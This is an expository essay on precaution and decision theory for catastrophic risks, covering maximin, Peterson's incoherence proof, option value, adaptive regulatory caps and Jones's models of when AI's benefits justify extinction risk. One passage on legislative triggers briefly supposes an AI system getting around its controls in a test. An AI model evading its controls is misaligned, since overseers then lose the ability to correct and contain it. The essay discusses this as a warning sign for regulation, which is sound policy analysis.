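In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply the strict version to AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against far less likely accidents that would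 kill far fewer people. They concede that a halt would mean giving up some of AI's benefits.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the best-known case for a strict rule by defending a restricted form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In his example, with one option you either get $100 or get shot, and with the other you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second because a slap is better than being shot. But if you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might reasonably prefer the first.

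Gardiner therefore took over three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, which Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.

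Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. If all these conditions hold, you could lose everything by taking the gamble, you stand to gain almost nothing you care about, and you have no estimate of the odds to reassure you.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, objects that this may be trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, of course they should. Governments argue about expensive precautions, so most of the dispute is about the second condition.

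Gardiner thinks climate change meets all three conditions: the climate system is too complex for reliable forecasts of the damage, stabilizing emissions is affordable, and the damage could be catastrophic. The first claim is weaker than it was in 2006, because scientists have since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, although the damage from high temperatures is still largely guesswork. Whether the second condition holds depends on how fast emissions are cut. In DICE, eliminating all emissions at once would have cost about 11% of world output in 2020, but the cost falls steeply over the century. Sunstein warns that spending whatever it takes right now would raise energy prices and probably cause more unemployment and poverty. Few people would consider those losses minor. The third condition holds if the worst case includes a collapse of food supplies.

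For advanced AI, the first condition is easier to meet, since there is no record of similar disasters and experts disagree widely. Human extinction clearly meets the third. The second is the hardest to meet, because the forgone gains may include lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay would mean 3 million deaths that it could have prevented.

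A defender of maximin can answer that the condition compares those gains with the worst case. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets "caring little" to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, 3 million deaths a year are terrible but not comparable to everyone's death. This argument works only if a ban guarantees the minimum. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In that case, a national ban would sacrifice some of the benefits without ruling out the worst case.

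*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule fits our intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation fit those intuitions better, and that such practices can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

### Does strict precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that its strong versions are incoherent. In *Precautions & nature*, he argues that regulation always creates risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids regulation, inaction "and every step in between". Banning genetically modified crops removes one uncertain danger but may deprive very poor people of cheap food. Missile defense might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider the risks on only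 one side of a choice.

This objection works against a rule that any possible harm triggers, but most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel's version accounts for this by requiring precautions to be proportional. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not recommend against the same precaution it calls for. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

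A rule against anything that could conceivably kill a million people would forbid advanced AI. It would also forbid banning AI, because the ban could conceivably prevent a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. Steel's remedy is to keep the safety target and raise the standard of evidence for harm just enough to make the rule consistent. The rule might then cover only harms with a mechanism that experiments support. If loss of control over AI met that standard and the loss of the vaccine did not, the rule could recommend a ban without also forbidding it. If both harms met it, the regulator would have to look for another measure, such as restricting the most dangerous systems while allowing medical research.

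Steel's requirements solve the logical problem, but people can still argue about which mechanisms have enough support. Someone who favors AI development will naturally set the standard low enough for the missing vaccine to pass. Steel also argues from history for leaning toward precaution. Regulators have repeatedly waited too long to act on emerging dangers, while many supposed examples of excessive precaution either were mild, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, or never led to any regulation. A ban on advanced AI would be much more burdensome than a label, so this record supports mild precautions better than it supports a ban.

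### Peterson's inconsistency proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle is a reasonable rule for decisions with possibly fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means any outcome below some cutoff of badness. The second and more general of his two theorems has four premises, given here in simplified form from Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*:

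1. Precaution: if two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, and the outcome is sufficiently more likely under one of them, prefer the other. This applies only if the chances are not negligible.
2. Archimedes: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
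4. Total order: people can rank any two acts, never prefer each to the other, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy all four. The main conflict is between the first two, and numbers make it easier to see:

| | Gain of 10 | Gain of 5 | Loss of 5 | Fatal loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

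The best outcome and the fatal one are both less likely under the second act. Both acts have an expected value of zero, so someone who goes by expected value is indifferent between them. The Archimedes premise implies that there is always some exactly fair exchange of this kind. But if 10 percentage points count as "sufficiently more likely", the precaution premise requires a strict preference for the second act, which contradicts indifference. Peterson concludes that the other three premises are reasonable and that the precaution premise must be rejected.

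Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but rejects three of the premises as Peterson states them. He objects that they require a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas people often invoke precaution because they fear an outcome that is not on the list. For example, the people who approved chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators did not foresee a hole in the ozone layer. He also rejects Archimedes, which Peterson introduced for this proof, because supporters of precaution deny that ordinary gains can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Finally, the precaution premise compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. If one act has a single fatal outcome with a 10% chance and another has five equally bad ones with a 6% chance each, the premise favors the second, even though its total chance of disaster is 30%.

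Later work has weakened the most important objection, the one to the Archimedes condition. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) proves more general versions of both theorems, which allow for likelihoods that can't be compared and values that can't be traded off. Its version of the first theorem needs neither dominance nor a total order. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) concludes more narrowly, from similar proofs, that precaution is hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

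Most people accept such trade-offs, so these results are a good reason not to use strict precaution as a general rule for choosing between acts. They don't rule out weaker uses, and Peterson himself allows the principle to guide what regulators believe or to set conditions on how they decide.

### Acting as if you had probabilities

Phillips-Robins disputes Gardiner's first condition, arguing that the idea of unknowable probabilities makes no sense for someone who has to act. New Yorkers may say that nobody can know the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still ride it to work, so they must think the chance is negligible. Officials make the same kind of implicit judgment whenever they adopt a policy or decline to.

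He also cites the Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that people who ignore the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose you would accept 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a disaster happens, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Someone who buys both pays you 90 cents and collects $1 from you either way. You avoid this loss only if your two prices add up to at least $1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1.

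In the $600 billion technology example, a regulator who insists on strict safeguards is acting as if the risks were at least one and a half times the estimates, and one who bans the technology is acting as if they were at least four times the estimates. Phillips-Robins also objects to maximin because excluding unrealistic threats requires a threshold, and he sees no way to set one without numbers. He adds that since no policy can rule out a pandemic altogether, every option has the same worst case, so maximin gives no basis for choosing among them.

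Sunstein replies that people's choices reveal only their beliefs, which may be unfounded. Even his two Labradors behave as if they had estimated the danger from passing cars. If you have to bet on the color of a ball from an urn without knowing the mix, you can pick a color, but your choice is no evidence of what the urn contains.

Every decision about a catastrophic risk implies a range of probabilities for the catastrophe, and officials should work out that range and publish it. But they cannot use it to justify the decision, because they derived it from the decision. When experts' estimates span a factor of 150, someone still has to choose how cautious to be, and probability theory does not determine that choice.

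The case for precaution may not depend on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution has a better basis in risk-avoidance, the view that worse scenarios deserve more weight even when we know exactly how likely they are. In the example, an official who gave the disaster twice the weight of its probability would choose strict safeguards without doubting any of the figures.

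### Sunstein's later defense of maximin

Sunstein has become more sympathetic to maximin, though he keeps his earlier objection. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) still calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but describes four conditions under which it is attractive. His *Averting Catastrophe* argues that it may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

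According to a 2024 paper, whether to focus on avoiding the worst case depends mainly on how much worse it is than the other bad outcomes and on what we lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst, with no known probabilities. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, we would ban it, which would be silly. If the worst case were instead millions of deaths and the best case a slightly cheaper product, a ban would be sensible. Officials can often make this rough comparison without any probabilities.

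He accepts that pure ignorance is rare, because officials can usually at least place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. For AI, he also warns that eliminating the worst case would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His later view therefore supports cheap safeguards much more firmly than it supports a long halt.

### Why climate policy moved to targets

Governments have already replaced a calculation with a limit in climate policy. In the 2000s, economists mostly recommended a carbon price equal to the social cost of carbon. In 2010, governments agreed to keep warming below 2 °C, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep it "well below" 2 °C and to try to stay below 1.5 °C. Many later set a date for reaching net-zero emissions.

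Governments chose a limit on warming partly because nobody could agree on how much damage it would do, and partly because the physics made a limit practical. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so warming continues roughly until net emissions reach zero. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C. If governments want no more than another 0.5 °C, the world can emit about 1,100 billion tonnes more, and they can divide that amount among countries and years. Voters and courts can also enforce a target date for net zero more easily than an optimal carbon price, which changes with every new study.

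Setting a limit changed how Britain valued carbon emissions. In 2007, officials valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at about £25, using damage estimates from the Stern Review. After Parliament made emissions targets legally binding in 2008, the government switched to values based on the cost of meeting them. Suppose a target requires cuts of 30 million tonnes, and the available cuts are 10 million tonnes at £40 a tonne, 10 million at £120, 10 million at £245 and 10 million at £400. The most expensive cut needed to meet the target costs £245 a tonne, so every department values a tonne at £245. On that basis, a rail project that saves carbon for £200 a tonne is worthwhile, but one that costs £300 a tonne is not.

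The real calculation uses detailed models, but the principle is the same. In 2021 the government set a central value of £245 a tonne for that year, rising to £378 by 2050, with a range of 50% either side. The 2021 figure was worth about $340, well above the $190 that the EPA later adopted based on estimates of damage.

Economists who prefer the damage-based price object that a target-based value does not measure the benefit of cutting emissions, so it cannot be used to judge whether the target is worth meeting. Joseph Aldy, Matthew Kotchen, Robert Stavins and James Stock made this objection in *Science* in 2021. In the example, tightening the target to 40 million tonnes would raise the value of a tonne to £400, although the harm from a tonne would be the same. If new evidence doubled the estimated damage, the value would stay at £245 until somebody changed the target.

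Separate national targets also waste money. A British department may spend £240 to avoid a tonne of emissions that another country could avoid for £20, with the same effect on the climate.

Fixing the quantity is risky too when costs are uncertain. Weitzman showed in 1974 that a regulator who is unsure of the cost should generally fix the quantity if each extra unit does much more harm than the last, and fix the price if harm per unit is nearly constant. A price suits carbon dioxide because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air, so harm per tonne hardly changes within a year. A known threshold for an ice sheet's collapse would favor a limit instead.

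The loss from a climate target depends on where governments set it. In the DICE-2023 model, the 2 °C limit gave up little of the optimal policy's gain, which is reasonable for a rule that countries could agree on. The 1.5 °C limit was infeasible in the model.

### When a limit makes sense

Analysts can first check whether the worst case is bounded. If an accident at a chemical plant could kill at most 1,000 people, the loss cannot exceed about $10 billion, and a $20 billion precaution would not be worth its cost even if the accident were certain. Weighing costs against benefits works well here, and a limit would only discard information. The case for a limit is stronger when the answer keeps changing as the analyst includes worse and worse cases, as it does under the assumptions of the dismal theorem.

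A precaution may also risk causing a catastrophe. Replacing coal plants over thirty years does not, but banning all fossil fuels next month would cut off fertilizer and food transport and could cause a famine. Maximin supports the slow replacement but doesn't clearly support or rule out the sudden ban. A halt to advanced AI is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current course creates more. A halt that only careful countries obeyed could also leave the most dangerous work to careless ones. Anyone proposing a halt has to compare these risks with the disaster the halt would prevent, even though a temporary halt also has option value.

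The last thing to check is whether anyone can measure what the limit restricts. Inspectors can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide and doses of a chemical, but not a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, since showing with 95% confidence that the chance was no higher would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Monthly risk ceilings for AI developers have the same problem.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose limits on computation. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, in monitored facilities. Inspectors could check much of this, because AI chips are expensive and few companies can make them. But Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system, and the amount falls as algorithms improve.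 If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years a permitted run could produce a system that would have needed 9 × 10^24 operations when the limit took effect, about twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The proposal therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which would be much harder to monitor than chips.

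## Acting now or waiting to learn more

Regulators who cannot yet tell how dangerous a technology is may be able to find out by waiting. An analyst who compares only adopting the technology now with never adopting it leaves out the option of waiting, which can be better than either.

### A two-period case

Suppose a technology yields $100 billion in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it in either period brings no benefit and causes a permanent loss of $1,500 billion. Leaving discounting aside, adopting now has an expected value of

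0.9 × $200bn − 0.1 × $1,500bn = $30bn

so the technology passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. But if researchers will discover the truth before the second period, a government that waits gives up one period's benefit and avoids any chance of the disaster. That is worth 0.9 × $100 billion, or $90 billion.

| Course of action | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
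| Adopt now | +$200bn | −$1,500bn | +$30bn |
| Wait and learn the truth | +$100bn | $0 | +$90bn |
| Wait and learn nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Trial at a tenth of full scale, then decide | +$110bn | −$150bn | +$84bn |

The third row applies if the danger can be discovered only by using the technology. The government would then learn nothing by waiting, and adopting in the second period would have an expected value of −$60 billion, so it would never adopt. The $90 billion in the second row is therefore the option value of waiting, since all of it comes from the information the government gains.

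Under the ordinary test, this technology is acceptable if the chance of danger is below about 11.8%. When waiting would reveal whether it is dangerous, adopting now is best only if that chance is below 6.25%. The value of waiting also depends on how good the research is. If the research would detect a real danger only 60% of the time, with no false alarms, waiting would be worth $30 billion, the same as adopting now.

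A small trial is the best choice when the danger can be discovered only by using the technology. Its expected loss in the first period is $6 billion, but the government learns from it whether to go ahead. This calculation assumes that a trial at a tenth of the scale does a tenth of the harm. If even a small trial could cause the full loss, as when a dangerous pathogen might escape from a single laboratory, the trial would be worth −$51 billion.

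The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a wilderness area. Development can be postponed but not undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more adds to the value of preserving the land, even for a society that doesn't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists often call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

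Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. The second and third rows of the table differ on this assumption, and most of the disagreement about AI in this literature is over whether it holds.

### When better knowledge justifies more caution

Developing a valley is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but with most pollutants, society can choose how much to use and partly make up for using too much today by using less later. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies such a case. People consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on the total amount consumed over two periods. The paper asks whether a society that expects research to reveal more about the danger before the second period should consume less today than a society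 that has the same beliefs about the danger but doesn't expect to learn more.

Expecting better information affects current consumption in two opposite ways. People will be able to adjust to the news, which makes them better off on average, so they can worry less and consume more now. But they will also respond strongly to very good or very bad news, which makes the future more variable and gives them a reason to consume less now.

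The second effect is larger only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more a person saves when future income becomes riskier. With the usual utility function, in which an extra dollar is worth c^(−η), risk aversion is η/c and prudence is (η + 1)/c. The condition is therefore

η + 1 > 2η, or η < 1

In one simulation with η at 0.5, expecting good research cuts today's consumption from 10 units to 4. If people also cannot remove the toxic stock later, consumption falls below 2. With η at 1, research has no effect unless people might want to remove some of the stock and can't. With η at 2, expected research and the inability to remove the stock have opposite effects, so today's consumption can rise or fall.

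Most of the analyses described so far use an η between 1 and 2. At those values, the prospect of better science alone is not a reason for more caution today. The danger may still justify a great deal of caution, since the result concerns only how expecting to learn more changes the best level of precaution. Gollier and Treich likewise conclude that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" is consistent with the irreversibility argument but generally has a weak economic basis.

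### Precaution can be irreversible too

Climate economists have also used option value to argue for delaying policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but spending to reduce it can also be irreversible. A government that builds carbon-capture plants and then learns that warming does little damage cannot get its money back. Gollier and his co-authors cite Charles Kolstad, who found that such irreversible spending can make early precaution a mistake. They also cite Alistair and David Ulph, who showed that even in a textbook model of global warming, the irreversibility of emissions can justify emitting more today.

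Suppose that carbon-capture plants cost $100 billion and are equally likely to prevent $240 billion of damage or only $20 billion. Building them now has an expected net value of $30 billion. The government could instead wait for better science and build only if the plants would prevent the larger amount. If waiting would forfeit a tenth of the benefit, it has an expected net value of $58 billion, so the government should wait. If waiting would forfeit half the benefit, that value falls to $10 billion, so the government should build now. The two choices are equally good when waiting forfeits a third.

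An analyst therefore has to compare the irreversible effects of each choice. An AI company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take back the copies. A government can repeal a rule requiring companies to report accidents with little loss. Strict rules are harder to reverse if they lead researchers to leave the field or a country to lose its industry, and nobody can recover the years of benefits lost to a long halt. Option value is a good argument for precautions that are reversible and sacrifice little. For those that sacrifice more, it may favor either acting now or waiting.

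### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) extends the problem to a whole economy over several decades. In the model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors using it at the time will not be able to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to remove language models even after learning that they harm students.

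Let h be the yearly hazard of disaster and z the chance that a sector gets stuck. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > h × z × present value of the losses if stuck

If z is zero, a sector should switch to the new technology as soon as it is better. Otherwise, waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the hazard h, the chance of a disaster per year. In one example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. The hazard is 1% a year at first and about 0.4% after 20 years without a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption speeds up as society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming.

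The model has a surprising result when the technology improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% with the old technology, a one-in-two chance of getting stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Their formula then gives these dates:

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
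| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster-growing technology is first adopted earlier because it sooner outperforms the old one by a useful margin. Adoption then proceeds more slowly because damage is assumed to grow with the technology's capabilities. A yearly loss that grows at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ has a present value of 1/(ρ − g) times its current size. With a 4% discount rate, that is 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but a few years' delay forfeits only a small part of them, whereas a sector that gets stuck with the technology suffers the damage forever.

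The claim about faster growth is a weaker guide to policy than the case for gradual adoption. The factor of 500 arises because growth is almost equal to the discount rate and because the model values a dollar equally however rich people become (η = 0). Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1, the discount rate would rise one-for-one with growth, so the present value would be the same multiple of current damage at both growth rates. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their treatment of risk is simplified. In the journal version (2024), they limit the claim about faster growth to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

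Without regulation, companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it across sectors in the wrong order, because a social media platform can profit from disinformation that endangers democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about every sector to set the taxes. A simpler option is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

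### Learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, time alone reveals the danger, even if nobody uses the technology. The Toronto economist Joshua Gans dropped that assumption. In the two-period model of Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the chance of detecting a real danger equals the share of full scale at which people use the technology. The best policy depends on how people learn and whether they can go back:

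| | If only use reveals harm | If research alone reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Learning speeds up adoption | No effect |
| Irreversible, and adoption looks worthwhile today | Learning slows adoption | Learning slows adoption |
| Irreversible, and adoption looks unwise today | Learning may speed up adoption | No effect |

Suppose a technology brings $100 billion in benefits each period, might do $500 billion of damage each period, and is easy to withdraw. A government that could learn nothing more would adopt it only if the chance of damage were below 20%. If one period of full use would reveal whether the technology does the damage, adopting it is worthwhile up to a 33% chance of damage, because the government can withdraw it if it does.

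Gans argues that laboratory tests can miss how people respond to a technology. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but change people's behavior once everyone uses it. An early test might also lead a regulator to ban something useful, such as a chatbot that reduces students' motivation at first but helps them learn over several years. These are good reasons to learn from actual use when harms appear gradually. But Gans mainly has familiar harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

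His assumption about detection also weakens the case for small trials. In the two-period case above, a trial at a tenth of full scale would have only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a real danger, and would be worth $3 billion instead of $84 billion. The best first step would then be to adopt at 80% of full scale, which is worth $36 billion. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. This works only if the experiments reveal far more than their size would suggest, for example because testers try to cause harm instead of waiting for it to appear.

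### A speed limit for companies that know more

Companies usually know more about their own technology than regulators do, and they may gain more by pressing ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how to regulate a company when regulators don't know what it will learn or how much risk it wants to take. In their model, people learn both by scaling the technology up and by waiting, but they can't scale it back down.

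The proposed solution is an adaptive cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. Officials work out the path they would choose if they controlled the technology and had only their own information. The company may go more slowly than that path but not faster, and it pays no tax as long as it stays within the cap. Officials adjust the path as they learn more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee. For each policy, they consider the combination of company knowledge and company motives that would be worst for society, and calculate society's expected payoff. The cap makes this lowest payoff as high as possible. It equals what officials would achieve by running the technology themselves, so society can only gain from the company's extra knowledge. Officials still estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful, whereas maximin ignores probabilities,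 and they assume the worst only about the company.

The cap works because a company that likes risk more than society does will stop early only if it has learned something bad, in which case society would want to stop too. Its decision to continue is much less reassuring. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe how a run of good luck can mislead such a company. Suppose society should continue only if the chance of serious harm is below 5%, while the company will continue at anything below 15%. Several months without a disaster might lower the company's estimate from 14% to 12%, making it more confident in continuing when society would still want it to stop. A firm limit prevents this whatever the company believes.

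Of the policies that offer this guarantee, the cap is also the only one officials would have no reason to abandon later. That matters because a company that expects officials to give in may change its behavior to get easier rules.

The proof assumes that the technology is either beneficial or harmful, that officials can measure its scale, and that they can enforce a hard limit. It covers a single company, so it doesn't cover a foreign rival that ignores the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it, and how to enforce it. They wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. By their own argument that good luck can mislead, that record is only weak evidence of safety.

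### Trials, review dates and triggers

A trial is useful only if somebody can stop the technology afterwards. In the two-period case, the trial's value would fall from $84 billion to −$51 billion if companies went on to full adoption regardless of the result. Regulators should therefore decide before a trial begins what result would end it and who has the power to end it. Gans adds that stopping is easier if there is an alternative. He suggests funding several designs for AI systems, because the nuclear industry settled early on reactors chosen to meet military needs and found it hard to switch to safer ones.

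*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which compares climate policy with AI, recommends that regulators plan from the start to review and update their rules. It gives four reasons: regulators know little about a new technology at first, the technology keeps changing, its worst and best outcomes may be extreme, and people may respond to a rule by evading it or turning against regulation. It therefore advises regulators to prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it.

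Climate policy already works partly this way. Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit new pledges every five years. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) presents this kind of governance as a useful model for AI, but notes that it has kept the world's attention on climate change and has not yet been shown to meaningfully reduce emissions. Regular reviews achieve little unless someone is required to act on them.

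Five years is also far too long for AI. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example, a limit on computation would in effect be three times looser after one year and 243 times looser after five.

A temporary rule can fail by becoming permanent. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports changing them, because agreement on regulation is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. If researchers showed after three years that the danger in the original worked example did not exist, keeping the rule for the remaining seven would waste $140 billion.

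A temporary rule can also lapse just before the danger arrives. On Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, the chance that a disaster is still coming falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years without one. Legislators who let a rule expire because nothing had happened would remove it while most of the danger remained, and the rule may be the reason nothing happened. A five-year halt does not protect against a system that becomes dangerous in its sixth year, unless people use the time to make it safer.

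Legislators can reduce both risks by choosing carefully what happens to a rule if they take no further action. An expensive rule against a reversible harm should expire unless legislators renew it. A rule against a permanent loss should stay in force until developers pass a stated safety test. Regulators should have a deadline for judging the results so they can't delay forever.

Triggers can replace some of the dates. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect automatically, depending on what AI does. Legislatures then don't have to spend time agreeing on a law in an emergency. But if the loss would be permanent, the trigger has to be a warning sign, such as a system getting around its controls in a test, because a law that takes effect after the disaster is too late. Developers also have an incentive to avoid setting off the trigger,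 or not to report it when they do, so someone else should do the measuring.

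## Weighing AI's benefits against its dangers

The main drawback of precaution with advanced AI may be that it delays the benefits. If AI could double incomes within a decade or cure most diseases, each year of delay would forgo large gains, but haste would be dangerous if AI could also kill everyone. A government can accept the danger, refuse the technology, or wait until it is safer. Models of this choice give answers ranging from stopping at once to accepting a 97% chance of extinction, and a few inputs account for most of the difference.

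### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones's condition for accepting another year of AI-driven growth, h × v < g, comes from a model in which society chooses when to stop. AI makes consumption per person grow at rate g, and each year of running it carries a hazard h of extinction. After T years society switches it off, consumption stays where it is, and the danger ends. The best T maximizes

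e^(−hT) × u(c)

which is the chance of survival multiplied by the welfare from a year at the final level of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale every outcome equally.

Running AI for one more year costs a fraction h of the chance of survival and adds g to consumption. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g / h

where v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Because v rises as people get richer, a technology that was worth starting eventually stops being worth the risk.

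Suppose growth is 10% a year, the hazard is 1% a year, and the curvature of utility, η, is 2. The solution takes five steps:

1. Count today's American consumption as 1 and death as zero welfare. With η = 2, a year of life brings welfare of u(c) = ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant that makes living better than dying.
2. An extra unit of consumption adds 1/c² to welfare, so v(c) = (ū − 1/c) × c = ūc − 1.
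3. For an average American today, v is about 6, so ū = 7.
4. The ratio g/h is 10. Setting 7c − 1 = 10 gives c = 1.57.
5. Consumption reaches that level after ln(1.57)/0.10 = 4.5 years. By then the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

| Years of running AI | Consumption | Chance of survival | Welfare if people survive | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
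| 4.5 | 1.6 | 95.6% | 6.36 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 90.5% | 6.63 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 81.9% | 6.86 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 67.0% | 6.98 | 4.68 |

People's yearly welfare is already 6 and cannot exceed 7, however rich they become, so they would be risking everything to gain at most a sixth more. Even the best choice raises expected welfare by little more than 1%. Ten years of AI growth would nearly triple consumption, but given the risk, expected welfare would be no higher than if that growth had never started.

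With log utility (η = 1), welfare has no upper limit and v rises much more slowly, as 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times today's level and the chance of extinction is one in three. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, g/h is only 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should stop at once whatever the value of η. With log utility, doubling the hazard therefore changes the best plan from 40 years to none. Jones calls his two hazard figures "completely made up", and expert estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two. His model helps show which facts matter, but it can't determine whether a government should proceed.

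### When AI also lengthens lives

A technology that produced 10% growth would probably also improve medicine. Jones includes medical improvements in a second model, where society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He discounts the future by a further 1% a year, so welfare counts for 2% less with each year into the future.

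With η = 2, the value of the future without AI is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

The first term is the value of living at the welfare limit of 7 forever. The second is the shortfall from that limit, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster. Growth of 10% raises the sum to 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 342. Adopting AI is then worth a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption starting immediately would raise the sum only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

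If AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5% a year, the sum becomes 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10), or 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Unlike extra income, extra years of life aren't subject to the limit on how good a year can be. A lower chance of dying from cancer also directly offsets a higher chance of dying in an AI disaster, since both are chances of death.

| Highest risk worth accepting | η close to 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
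|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In this model, a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster. To check whether that explains the result, Jones uses a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy would still justify a risk of up to 50% in that case.

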